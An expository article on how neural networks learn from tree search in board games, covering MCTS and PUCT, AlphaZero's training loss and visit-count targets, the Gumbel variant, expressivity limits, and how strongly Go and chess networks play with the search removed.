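# Learned policies, value functions and explicit search: what trained networks keep of a search and what they optimise

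## Policies, value functions and tree search

Programs that play board games have traditionally chosen their moves by search. They generate possible continuations from the current position, estimate how good the resulting positions are, and play the move that leads to the best one. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also trained neural networks to output a good move directly, often using the results of a search as training data. Such a network gives in one step an answer that the search reached by examining hundreds or thousands of continuations. It is not obvious how much of the search the network keeps, or whether a network that learned from a search also searches or pursues a goal of its own. Most measurements on these questions come from chess, Go, the connection game Hex and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where researchers can check whether an answer is right.

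The older design pairs a search function, which generates continuations, with an evaluation function, which scores each position. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) traces this pairing from a 1952 paper by Alan Turing to Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In programs like Deep Blue, people wrote most of the evaluation function by hand. DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in 2017, learned from its own games how to evaluate positions and which moves to prioritise in its search.

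### The terms, in a game with four counters

In a simple game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The *state* is everything that matters for the rest of the game, here the number of counters left for the player whose turn it is. An *action* is a legal move. The *reward* is the quantity a player tries to maximise, here +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end.

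A *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Tossing a coin between the legal moves is a policy, and so is always leaving three counters when possible. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the average reward from state $s$ when play follows $\pi$. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) gives these standard definitions of $V^\pi$ and $Q^\pi$.

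A value always belongs to some way of playing on, which is easy to forget. In the counter game the same state can look good or bad depending on who is playing:

| Counters left | Value if both sides toss a coin | Value if both sides play perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | +0.25 | +1 |

With three counters left, a perfect opponent always wins, because either move leaves a pile the opponent can clear. An opponent who chooses moves by coin toss sometimes fails to clear it, so the position is half as bad.

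With four counters left and all later moves decided by coin toss, taking one counter has an action value of +0.5 and taking two has a value of 0. A player who always chose the action with the higher value would play this game perfectly, even though the values were calculated for players who toss coins. Using a policy's action values to get a better policy in this way is called *policy improvement*. Nobody can compute a full table of these values for chess, so programs estimate them and use search to correct the estimates.

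### One simulation of the search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree with the current state at its root. Each branch is a move, and the program stores how often the search has followed it and the average result. The tree grows through repeated *simulations*. *Beyond Games* (Kemmerling, Lütticke and Schmitt, 2023), a review of the method's uses outside games, divides each simulation into four phases: selection, expansion, evaluation and back-propagation (or backing up).

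In selection, the simulation walks down from the root and picks a move at every state it meets. AlphaZero and its relatives pick by a variant of a rule called PUCT:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)} \,\right]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result so far of the simulations that took move $a$ in state $s$. $P(s,a)$ is the prior, the probability that the network's policy gives the move before any search. $N(s)$ counts the visits to the state and $N(s,a)$ counts the visits to the move. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second favours moves with a high prior, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often.

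Suppose that, with four counters left, a network gives taking one a prior of 0.3 and taking two, the losing move, a prior of 0.7. Four simulations have taken one counter, with an average result of 0.4, and six have taken two, with an average of 0.1. If $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1.5, as in Braun's *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), taking one scores $0.4 + 1.5 \times 0.3 \times \sqrt{10}/5$, or about 0.68, and taking two scores $0.1 + 1.5 \times 0.7 \times \sqrt{10}/7$, or about 0.57. The eleventh simulation therefore takes one counter, even though that move has the lower prior.

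That leads to three counters with the opponent to move, and the rule applies again. Say that earlier simulations tried only one reply there, taking one. The untried reply, taking two, has a denominator of 1 and so a large bonus, and the simulation follows it to a state with a single counter left. This state is not yet in the tree. The search adds it, which is expansion, and runs the network on it once, which is evaluation. The network returns a policy for the new state and an estimate of its value, say +0.9 for the player to move. (If the new state ends the game, the rules supply the result and the network is not needed.)

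The search then backs the value up along the path to the root, reversing its sign at each move because a good position for one side is bad for the other. The opponent's reply receives −0.9, and the root move, taking one, receives +0.9. The root move's visit count rises from four to five and its average from 0.4 to 0.5. The next simulation then starts from the root.

Earlier versions of MCTS had no network. They evaluated a new state by playing random moves from it to the end of the game, and their selection rule had no prior, so it initially treated all moves alike. The alpha-beta search of conventional chess engines assumes the best reply at every turn and passes that reply's value up the tree, whereas AlphaZero's MCTS passes up an average. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, suggest that averaging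 suits a neural network because its errors tend to cancel over a large subtree, while a search for the best reply carries the largest error to the root. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second against 70 million for Stockfish, the champion engine of 2016, and lost none of their 100 games.

When the simulations finish, the program calculates the share that went through each move at the root. If 720 of 800 simulations started by taking one counter and 80 started by taking two, the visit shares are 0.9 and 0.1. The network's initial probabilities for these moves were 0.3 and 0.7.

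### The AlphaZero loop and expert iteration

AlphaZero turns that difference into training data. Silver and colleagues describe a loop that starts with the rules of the game and a network $f_\theta$ with random parameters $\theta$. The network takes a state and returns a vector of move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$. The program then plays against itself, running a search of 800 simulations for every move, and the network supplies the search's priors and evaluations. During training, the program samples each move in proportion to its visit count and adds random noise to the priors at the root, so that the search also explores moves the network rates poorly.

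For every position the program keeps the visit shares, which Silver and colleagues write as $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. This is the *visit-count target*. At the end of the game it also records the result $z$, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c_{\text{reg}}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term moves the value estimate towards the result of the game. The second, a cross-entropy, moves the move probabilities towards the visit shares. Its mathematical properties determine much of what a network can learn from a search. The third term penalises large parameters. The improved network guides the next searches, which produce better targets for further training. For chess, this loop ran through 44 million games, and the program overtook Stockfish after four hours on thousands of specialised chips.

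The value output is trained on games in which both sides searched before every move. It therefore estimates how a position turns out between two searching players, even when the network is later run without search. Some systems with the same design change the training target. Braun, for example, blends in a small share of the search's own value estimate.

Anthony and colleagues had described the general scheme earlier in 2017, under the name *expert iteration*. It combines a slow expert, usually a tree search, with a fast apprentice, usually a neural network. The apprentice plays games against itself to produce a set of positions. The expert searches each position, and a new apprentice trains to imitate the expert's choices. The search then uses the new apprentice, which makes the expert stronger. AlphaZero follows the same cycle, but its positions come from games that the searching player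 plays. It also trains one network continuously, while the basic form of expert iteration trains a new apprentice each round. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes the search in both methods as improving the policy by several moves' worth of planning at once, whereas the counter game above needed only a single greedy step.

The expert, a tree search, can find strong play from one position, but its results don't carry over to the next. The apprentice, a neural network, generalises those results to positions that have not been searched. According to Anthony and colleagues, the rate of improvement depends on how much better the expert plays than the current apprentice and how closely the next apprentice matches the expert. Improvement would stop if the apprentice could not learn from the search results.

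The apprentice greatly improves the search. Anthony and colleagues added a trained policy network to a plain MCTS program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to join two opposite edges of the board with a chain of stones. The new program won 97% of its games against the old one. Doubling the number of simulations instead, which takes about as much computing time as adding the network, gave a win rate of only 56%.

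### Running the network alone

*Distillation* means training a network to reproduce the output of a slower or stronger procedure. The AlphaZero loop repeatedly distils a search into a network. The search remains ordinary program code outside the network, so it can be removed. *Searchless play* means running the network once on a position, from input to output (one *forward pass*), and playing the move with the highest probability.

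The network researchers have examined most closely in this way belongs to Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source chess engine that volunteers launched in 2018 to recreate AlphaZero's success. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy network without the search. Their version learned from searches that an earlier model had carried out, rather than going through the loop itself, which makes it a rather pure case of distillation.

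A chess network can play much worse without search. Braun's small network reached an Elo rating of 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their score against each other; a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent. Larger networks play far better than this one without search, and how far they still fall short of play with search is a question for the training experiments.

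### Direct and amortised optimisation

The contrast between searching and running a network is one instance of a more general one. *Direct optimisation* chooses an output by comparing candidates against an objective at the time of the decision. If $J(s,a)$ measures how good action $a$ is in state $s$, the system computes

$$a^* = \arg\max_a J(s,a)$$

afresh for the state in front of it. *Amortised optimisation* does the work in advance. It starts from a collection $D$ of states paired with good answers $y$, and finds parameters that make a function reproduce the answers:

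$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,y)\sim D}\big[L(y, f_\theta(s))\big]$$

where $L$ measures the error. At decision time the system only evaluates $f_{\theta^*}(s)$. The word comes from accounting: a large cost, paid once, spreads over many cheap uses. Kemmerling and colleagues draw the same line between MCTS, which needs no training but pays for each decision and produces a policy for the current state only, and learned policies, which cost a lot to train and almost nothing to use. AlphaZero at play does both, since its direct optimisation relies on amortised estimates at every step.

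Neither definition specifies what the network computes during the forward pass. Training could in principle produce a function that compares candidate moves before giving its output, and researchers disagree about how likely that is. *Look-ahead* is computation that represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. *Internal search* also requires the network to generate alternatives, evaluate them and pick the best. With four counters left, a network looks ahead if it represents the line "take one, the opponent takes two, take the last" and takes one because of it. To count as searching, it would also have to work out what follows from taking two and compare the two lines.

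Jenner and colleagues looked for look-ahead along one line, the *principal variation*, in which both sides make their best moves. They state that they did not test whether Leela compares different lines. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports evidence that Leela's network considers several sequences of moves. Considering several lines is closer to a search, though a network could represent them without choosing among them.

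### Probes and interventions

Researchers test such claims by examining a network's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some fact from the activations, such as the move a player will make two turns later. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that fact. The probe may compute part of the answer itself, however, so Jenner and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random parameters, for comparison. A network can also carry information that it never uses. To check for this, researchers use an *intervention*, in which they change some activations during a forward pass and see whether the output changes. They may set an activation to zero, which is *ablation*, or replace it with its counterpart from another run, which is *activation patching*. Jenner and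 colleagues ran the network on a chess puzzle and on a version of the puzzle with one small alteration, such as an extra piece. They then patched single activations from the altered run into the original one and measured how far the network's preference for the winning move fell. A fall shows that the output depends on the information in that activation. Almost any damage can make a network play worse, though, so the result means little unless the same change elsewhere in the network has a smaller effect.

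The relation between a search and the network that learned from it raises three questions. The first is whether the network keeps only the search's preference among moves or also something of the lines of play behind it. The second is what the network loses when one forward pass replaces thousands of continuations, and in which positions this is noticeable. The third is what the resulting system optimises. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss given above, which is the *training objective*. A *learned objective*, also called a mesa-objective, would be a goal that the trained network represents internally and uses to choose its outputs. A network can score well on the training objective with or without a learned objective.

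## Theory: what a network trained on search is asked to match, and what it cannot hold

The policy part of AlphaZero's loss compares two lists of numbers, the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and the search's visit shares $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. A network usually produces its probabilities with a softmax, a function that turns one score per move into probabilities that add up to 1. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the score of move $a$ is then simply

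$$p(a) - \pi(a)$$

Two searches of the same position that end with the same visit shares therefore change the policy in the same way, however different their trees were. Anything else the search found can reach the network only indirectly, through the value target or the choice of training positions.

### What the visit shares approximate

The designers of AlphaZero wrote the PUCT selection rule by hand, and the visit shares look like a by-product of it. Grill, Altché and colleagues showed in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) that they approximate the solution of a well-defined problem. Let $q(a)$ be the action value that the search has found for move $a$, $P(a)$ the prior, and $y$ any candidate policy for the position. The problem is to find the $y$ that maximises

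$$\sum_a q(a)\,y(a) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P,y), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P,y)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{y(a)}$$

The first sum is the average value of playing according to $y$, if the action values are right. The KL divergence measures how far $y$ has moved from the prior. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows without limit as $y$'s probability for a move that the prior includes approaches zero. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Without the penalty, the best $y$ would put all its probability on the move with the highest action value.

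At the best $y$, shifting a little probability from one move to another can't help. The derivative of the objective with respect to $y(a)$ must therefore be the same number, $\alpha$, for every move:

$$q(a)+\lambda\frac{P(a)}{y(a)}=\alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad y(a)=\frac{\lambda\,P(a)}{\alpha-q(a)}$$

$\alpha$ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. It has no simple formula, but a program can find it quickly by repeatedly halving an interval, because the sum falls as $\alpha$ rises.

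The link to the search comes from rewriting PUCT. With $k$ legal moves, $N$ simulations so far and $N(a)$ of them through move $a$, Grill and colleagues define the visit share as $\hat\pi(a)=(1+N(a))/(k+N)$, counting one extra visit per move so that no share is zero. If $\lambda = c_{\text{puct}}\sqrt{N}/(k+N)$, the PUCT rule becomes

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\left[\,q(a)+\lambda\,\frac{P(a)}{\hat\pi(a)}\,\right]$$

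The bracketed expression is the derivative above, evaluated at the current visit shares. Each simulation goes to the move whose share, if increased, would raise the objective fastest.

The next visit also goes to a move whose share of the visits is at or below its share in the solution. A move below its solution share has a bracket above $\alpha$, and a move above its solution share has a bracket below $\alpha$. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so at least one move is at or below its solution share. Because the rule picks the move with the highest bracket, it never picks one whose share is already too large, and so the visit shares track the solution.

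How close they get depends on the number of available moves, $k$. If the solution stayed fixed, the largest gap after $N$ simulations would be at most $(k-1)/(k+N)$. For 800 simulations, this bound is about 0.001 with two moves, 0.035 with thirty, and 0.31 with the 362 actions of full-size Go, where it guarantees very little. In a real search the solution also moves, because the action values change as the tree grows and $\lambda$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the result is best read as describing what a long search converges towards.

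### Different searches with the same target

Take a position with two moves. The network gives them priors of 0.8 and 0.2, the search finds action values of 0.5 and 0.7, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, which corresponds to about 220 simulations when $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1.5. The condition on $\alpha$ is

$$\frac{0.08}{\alpha-0.5}+\frac{0.02}{\alpha-0.7}=1$$

and its solution is $\alpha\approx 0.7306$. The target is then $0.08/0.2306\approx 0.35$ for the first move and $0.02/0.0306\approx 0.65$ for the second. The search has reversed the network's preference, but the prior still holds the target back from certainty.

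Several other situations lead to the same pair of numbers:

| Situation | Prior | Action values | $\lambda$ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good position, search overturns the prior | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.35, 0.65 |
| Roughly even position, same difference between moves | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.35, 0.65 |
| Moves equally good, search changes nothing | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.35, 0.65 |
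| Shorter search, difference twice as large | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.35, 0.65 |

Lowering both action values by 0.4 lowers $\alpha$ by 0.4 and leaves every $\alpha-q(a)$ unchanged. Values of −0.7 and −0.5, close to a lost game, would also give 0.35 and 0.65. The policy target therefore carries no information about whether the position is good. The network gets that information from the value target.

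When the action values are equal, the solution is the prior. A target of 0.35 and 0.65 may therefore come from a search that found something important or from one that found nothing. The program running the search can distinguish these cases because it has both the prior and the result. Braun's training program uses this information to sample positions more often when the search substantially changed the network's probabilities, but it doesn't change the target or its weight in the loss.

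The last row of the table combines the effects of search length and the difference in value between the moves. Only the ratio of the action values to $\lambda$ matters, so 50 simulations that find a large difference can produce the same target as 220 that find a small one. Some programs also rescale the action values. Grill and colleagues describe a version that subtracts the lowest value in the tree and divides by the range, so shrinking every value in the tree by the same factor does not change the result.

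Anyone who had the prior and $\lambda$ could recover part of the lost information. They could compute the difference between the action values in the first row as $0.1\times(0.8/0.347-0.2/0.653)=0.2$, and only the overall level, $\alpha$, would still be missing. But Braun's program does not store the prior in its training examples, which contain the position, its legal moves, the visit shares and the outcome target.

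The training target also keeps nothing of the search tree. Suppose a search gives a capture only 3% of its visits because the opponent has a quiet reply that traps the queen three moves later. The tree contains the reply, the trap and the evaluation at the end of the line, but the target records only 0.03 for the capture. Another capture that simply loses a pawn might also get 0.03, and the network would then be trained toward the same value for both. Each position in the line the players actually follow supplies its own target, but the program shuffles these examples among positions from other games, so the network doesn't receive them as a line of play. The refutation of a capture that nobody played usually produces no training example.

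A search works out better play for many positions at once. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026). When a policy may change only in a limited set of states, finding the best possible improvement amounts to solving a smaller decision problem made up of those states. With correct value estimates at the edge of the set, the solution does at least as well as a single greedy step. The states in a search tree form such a set, but only the root's improved policy becomes the target.

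The network may still have the missing information. To predict 0.03 for a poisoned capture in a position that was not in its training data, it may have to work out something about the reply. The loss depends only on the predicted number, so the network could either compute future moves or recognise the kind of position in which such captures fail. We can tell which it does only by examining its activations.

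### Exploration in the target

Visit shares also include visits that the search made only to explore. Soemers, Piette and colleagues made this criticism in *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* (2019). They wanted to extract readable strategies from trained policies, and a policy that copies the search's exploration gives probability to moves that are not part of any strategy. They trained policies on the search's action values instead of its visit counts, to maximise $\sum_a p(a)\,q(a)$ with no term for the prior. Across a range of board games, the resulting policies were less spread out and at least as strong as those trained on visit shares, and in some games significantly stronger. The policies were linear in a set of board features, so the result may differ for a deep network.

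The random noise that AlphaZero adds at the root also enters the target. In the Hex experiments of *Policy Gradient Search*, a quarter of the prior at the root was noise. Where all moves are equally good, the solution derived above equals the noisy prior, so the average target lies a quarter of the way from the network's own probabilities to equal probabilities. This does not weaken play in such a position, but an even spread of probability is not evidence that the search evaluated the moves as close.

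The cross-entropy makes the network keep this breadth. Up to a constant that does not depend on the network, it equals $\mathrm{KL}(\boldsymbol{\pi},\mathbf{p})$, which becomes very large when the network gives almost no probability to a move with a real share of the visits. A network that can't fit every target has to compromise between them. If it can't distinguish two positions whose targets for the same two moves are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), its best output is 0.5 for each move in both positions. In play without search, where only the top move counts, the choice between the two moves is then random.

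Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, found that the correct move was the second choice of Leela's released network in 71% of the tactical puzzles it failed. In those cases, training on visit shares had left the correct move ranked high enough that a small correction could put it first.

The policy can usually improve over several rounds of training. If the network in the first example learned its target exactly, the next search would start from priors of 0.35 and 0.65. With the same action values and $\lambda$, that search would raise the better move's probability to 0.87, and the following round would raise it to 0.96. The policy stops changing only when the search gives equal values to all the moves that still have probability.

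### Few simulations and the Gumbel variant

All this assumes that the visit shares describe a better policy than the prior, which may not be true when there are few simulations. Grill and colleagues give three reasons. First, a newly found good move takes time to accumulate visits. If a search of 800 simulations finds a winning move at the 700th, that move can gain only 100 more visits, an eighth of the total. Second, a small number of simulations allows only coarse shares, so a search with five simulations cannot give a move a share of 0.65. Third, a move that is never visited has a share of zero, however good it is.

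*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which search makes play worse. Three moves have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true values are 0, 0 and 1. Choosing at random according to the prior scores 0.2 on average. A program that uses two simulations to try the two moves with the highest priors finds that both are worth 0, plays one of them and scores 0. Without noise, AlphaZero's selection rule also tries those two moves, so its visit shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Training the network on those shares would teach it to stop playing the only good move, and the lower prior would make later searches less likely to try it. AlphaZero's root noise sometimes sends a simulation to the third move, but it can also spoil a prior that was already right.

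Their remedy changes which moves the search tries. The program draws a random number $g(a)$ for each move from the Gumbel distribution, which has a convenient property: the move with the highest $g(a)+\log P(a)$ is an exact random draw from the prior. The $n$ moves with the highest totals are $n$ such draws without repetition. The search evaluates these $n$ moves and then plays the one with the highest

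$$g(a)+\log P(a)+\sigma(q(a))$$

where $\sigma$ is any increasing function and the random numbers are the same as before.

This can't make play worse on average if the action values are correct. Without the last term, $\sigma(q(a))$, the winner would be a random draw from the prior. Adding that term can replace the winner only with a move whose action value is at least as high, since a move that was behind can overtake only by gaining more from $\sigma$. This holds for every draw of the random numbers, so it holds on average, even with only two simulations. In the three-move example, the good move is among the two drawn with probability $0.2+0.2+0.086$, or about 0.49. With a steep $\sigma$, the program plays it nearly every time it is drawn, so its average score is about 0.49, compared with 0.2 for the prior.

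In a real search the action values are noisy estimates, so one visit per move is not enough. Danihelka and colleagues use Sequential Halving to divide the simulations among the moves at the root. With 200 simulations and 16 sampled moves, the search runs four phases of 50 simulations each and discards half the remaining moves after each phase. The last two moves each receive about 25 simulations in the final phase. This method suits the root because only the final choice matters there, whereas the rule behind PUCT is designed to give good results averaged over all the simulations. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) uses the same search to guide an exact solver for integer optimisation problems, where the possible choices can also outnumber the available simulations.

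The training target changes as well. Danihelka and colleagues replace visit shares with

$$y(a)\;\propto\;P(a)\,\exp\big(\sigma(\tilde q(a))\big)$$

where $\tilde q(a)$ is the search's action value for a move it visited. For an unvisited move, $\tilde q(a)$ is the average value of the position under the prior. In the example, suppose that the search visited only the two worthless moves and that $\sigma(q)=2q$. The third move gets the average, 0.2, and the target becomes 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27. The good move's probability rises without a single visit, because both of the others turned out to be worse than average. In practice the program has to estimate this average, from the value network and the moves it did visit.

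This formula is closely related to Grill and colleagues' solution. Swapping the two arguments of the KL divergence in their objective gives $y(a)\propto P(a)\exp(q(a)/\lambda)$. For priors of 0.8 and 0.2, values of 0.5 and 0.7 and a $\lambda$ of 0.1, both versions produce 0.35 and 0.65. The results diverge when the values are further apart. With values of 0.5 and 0.9, the second move gets 0.81 from Grill and colleagues' solution and 0.93 from the exponential. The Gumbel variant makes the target more reliable, but the target holds no more of the search than visit shares do. Adding a constant to every action value still leaves it unchanged, and it still omits the replies.

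How much this matters depends on the number of simulations. Danihelka and colleagues tested this on MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns a model of the game instead of receiving the rules. On a 9×9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. Both programs played with 800 simulations in the strength tests, so the difference came from training. At 400 simulations per move on the full board, MuZero did very well, and the Gumbel version matched or exceeded it.

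Grill and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has at most 18 actions. With five simulations, most of the improvement came from training on the exact solution instead of the visit shares. With 50, this change made no noticeable difference. A chess position typically has a few dozen legal moves, so at AlphaZero's 800 simulations the visit shares should approximate the exact solution reasonably well.

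More recent work refines the target further. Oren and colleagues start from the exponential formula and allow for doubt about each action value. They multiply a move's estimated advantage over the average by

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_a^2}$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the error in that estimate and $\tau^2$ is the variance expected among true advantages. An estimate as noisy as the differences it should measure counts for half. They report better results from this rule in several settings, including Gumbel AlphaZero on 9×9 Go and chess. It also adds one more ambiguity, since a large but doubtful advantage and a small certain one can now yield the same target.

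### The value target

The value output learns from the results of games in which both players search. Its squared error is smallest on average when $v$ equals the mean of those results:

$$v^*(s)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,z \mid s,\ \text{both players search before every move}\,]$$

According to Miłosz and colleagues, the released Leela network has the same targets as AlphaZero. Its policy output is trained to match visit shares from the search, and its value output is trained to match game results.

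The searching players are not at their best during training, because they sample some of their moves. In the Hex runs of *Policy Gradient Search*, they sampled for the first 30 moves of each game and then played the most visited move. Braun's program also softens the result for positions far from the end of the game, to reward quicker wins, and replaces the result with a search's estimate when a game reaches the maximum length. Such a network's output is therefore close to, but not exactly, the expected result between two searching players who play slightly below their best.

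The value output can be far from the expected result of the network playing alone. For example, White might have a position that wins only if White finds five difficult moves in a row. When both players search, White wins nearly every time, so the training results average about +0.9. If the network without search finds each move with probability 0.8, it finds all five with probability $0.8^5$, or about 0.33. If it loses whenever it misses a move, its average result is about −0.34. The value output would still be about +0.9, which is correct for the games it was trained on. For the same reason, anyone trying to recover the reward behind a value function must first establish whose play the values describe.

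The same applies to the policy target, because the action values in a search come from value outputs at the leaves of the tree, which estimate results for players who continue to search. Suppose a sacrifice is worth 0.6 to a player who searches but −0.3 to the network alone, because the follow-up is hard, and a queen exchange is worth 0.3 to both. The target favours the sacrifice, so a network that matches the target perfectly at this move and then plays on without search will average −0.3 instead of the 0.3 it would get from the exchange.

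Soemers and colleagues make this preference an explicit objective, training the policy to choose the move after which a tree search would do well. They chose this objective because a policy trained for its own results learns to avoid any part of the game that it plays badly, even when the best line runs through it, and a strategy extracted from such a policy would give a misleading picture of the game. Someone who wants the strongest player without search would want the policy to avoid those parts.

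Miłosz and colleagues add that the training positions come from games between players that search, while the network without search is weaker and reaches different positions. They tried to remove both mismatches at once by training Leela's network further on games it played against itself without search, with rewards based on the results. After about two thousand training steps, it solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%, and found 81% of forced mates in four moves, up from 77%. Its strength in whole games was the same or slightly higher. These small gains suggest that the mismatches do little harm in a network this strong, though two thousand steps is a short run and more training might bring larger gains.

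### Simple rules with complicated optimal policies

A network must also be able to represent the function it learns, and for some problems a good policy is much more complicated than the problem's rules. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) proved this for a problem they constructed in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

The state is a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. Action 0 doubles the number and drops the whole part, which shifts its binary digits one place to the left. Action 1 does the same and then adds $2^{-H}$, where $H$ is roughly the number of steps over which future rewards still matter. The reward at each step is 1 if the first binary digit is 1 and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for taking action 1.

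When $H=4$, action 0 takes the binary state 0.10110 to 0.0110, and action 1 takes it to 0.0111, where the fourth digit is 1 instead of 0. That 1 earns a reward when it reaches the front a few steps later. The best policy is therefore to take action 1 if digit $H+1$ of the current state is 0, and action 0 if it is 1.

The graph of each action's rule has at most three straight pieces. The best policy switches between the actions each time digit $H+1$ changes, so it has $2^{H+1}$ pieces, which is 32 for $H=4$ and about two million for $H=20$. A ReLU network also computes a function made of straight pieces, and with a single hidden layer of $d$ units it has at most $d+1$ of them. Dong and colleagues prove that any policy made of straight pieces needs a number of them that grows exponentially with $H$ to earn at least 92% of the best possible reward. A network of fixed depth can therefore reach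 that level only if its width grows faster than any polynomial in $H$.

Planning avoids this limit because it needs only the simple rules. Looking $k$ steps ahead and then using a learned action-value function gives a policy with about $2^k$ times as many pieces as that function has. Network depth also helps, since the maximum number of pieces can multiply with each layer, so the theorem does not rule out a network whose depth grows with $H$. Dong and colleagues also generated simple rules at random and found that the best action values were often much more complicated than the rules, so the effect does not require a contrived example.

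It is doubtful how far this result carries over to board games, because the difficulty in the construction depends on how the network receives the state. If the input were a list of binary digits rather than a single number, the best policy would simply be to read digit $H+1$. A chess network receives the board square by square, and there is no comparable proof of how many pieces a good chess policy has as a function. Dong and colleagues also point out that the rules of a problem can be more complicated than its values. The theorem shows that a search can be much easier to write down than the policy it produces, but not how often this happens.

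### Generalised chess and the 8×8 board

Generalised chess extends chess to an $n\times n$ board with more pieces. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position in this game takes time exponential in $n$ in the worst case, if no rule like the fifty-move rule limits the length of a game.

A transformer, the architecture of Leela's recent networks, can have a fixed number of layers and use the same parameters for every board size. The time for a forward pass then grows only polynomially in $n$, so for large enough $n$ it is less than the exponential time that Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's result requires for deciding positions. If such a network always chose a winning move when one existed, a program could use it to decide positions faster than that result allows. So no such network can play generalised chess perfectly on all board sizes,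 however long it is trained.

Fixed depth restricts the network further, because the number of successive steps it can carry out does not grow with the board. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose gates can compare the number of active inputs with a threshold. Most theorists expect TC⁰ to be much smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, though nobody has proved it.

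The argument does not establish a limit for ordinary chess, because it concerns growth with $n$ and the 8×8 board has a fixed size. That board has a finite number of positions, something like $10^{44}$, so in principle a large enough network could store a perfect move for each. Nobody could build a network that large, but the theorem gives no minimum size for a network that plays perfectly. The theorem also concerns perfect play in the worst case. The hard positions in such proofs are artificial constructions, and a network could fail on all of them and still play very well in positions that come up in games.

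The theorem also can't separate a network from the search that trained it, because AlphaZero's search with 800 simulations per move takes polynomial time too and so can't play generalised chess perfectly either. Whether the network can match the search remains open.

A more relevant difference between a forward pass and a search is how many steps each can carry out in sequence. Braun's network has 14 main blocks of layers. A forward pass runs through them once. A search with 800 network evaluations runs through them 800 times, for a total of 11,200 block computations, and uses earlier results to choose each new position. If refuting a move requires a long chain of dependent steps, the search has enough steps for it, but the forward pass may not. However, a forward pass can examine many squares and pieces in parallel, and patterns learned in training can replace calculation. No theorem establishes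 how far these abilities make up for having fewer sequential steps on the 8×8 board, so researchers have to measure this by training networks and testing them without search.

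## Training experiments: how well a network plays with the search removed

The simplest way to measure what one forward pass keeps of a search is to remove the search from a program that normally uses it and see how much weaker the program gets. Researchers have done this since at least 2017. They have also trained networks specifically to play without search, which gives a better idea of how well a network can play that way.

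### Early results in Go and Hex

The results from 2017 to 2021 are now mostly of historical interest, because the networks were small or old by current standards. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Its final version trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. With five seconds of search per move, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185 in a tournament of Go programs. The same network without search, always playing its most probable move, reached 3,055. The gap of 2,130 points implies that the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. That is too few to measure directly, so the ratings depend on results against programs of intermediate strength.

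The raw network was still a strong player. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 using a search spread over 176 graphics processors, had a rating of 3,144 in the same tournament. Based on these ratings, the raw network would score about 37% against it.

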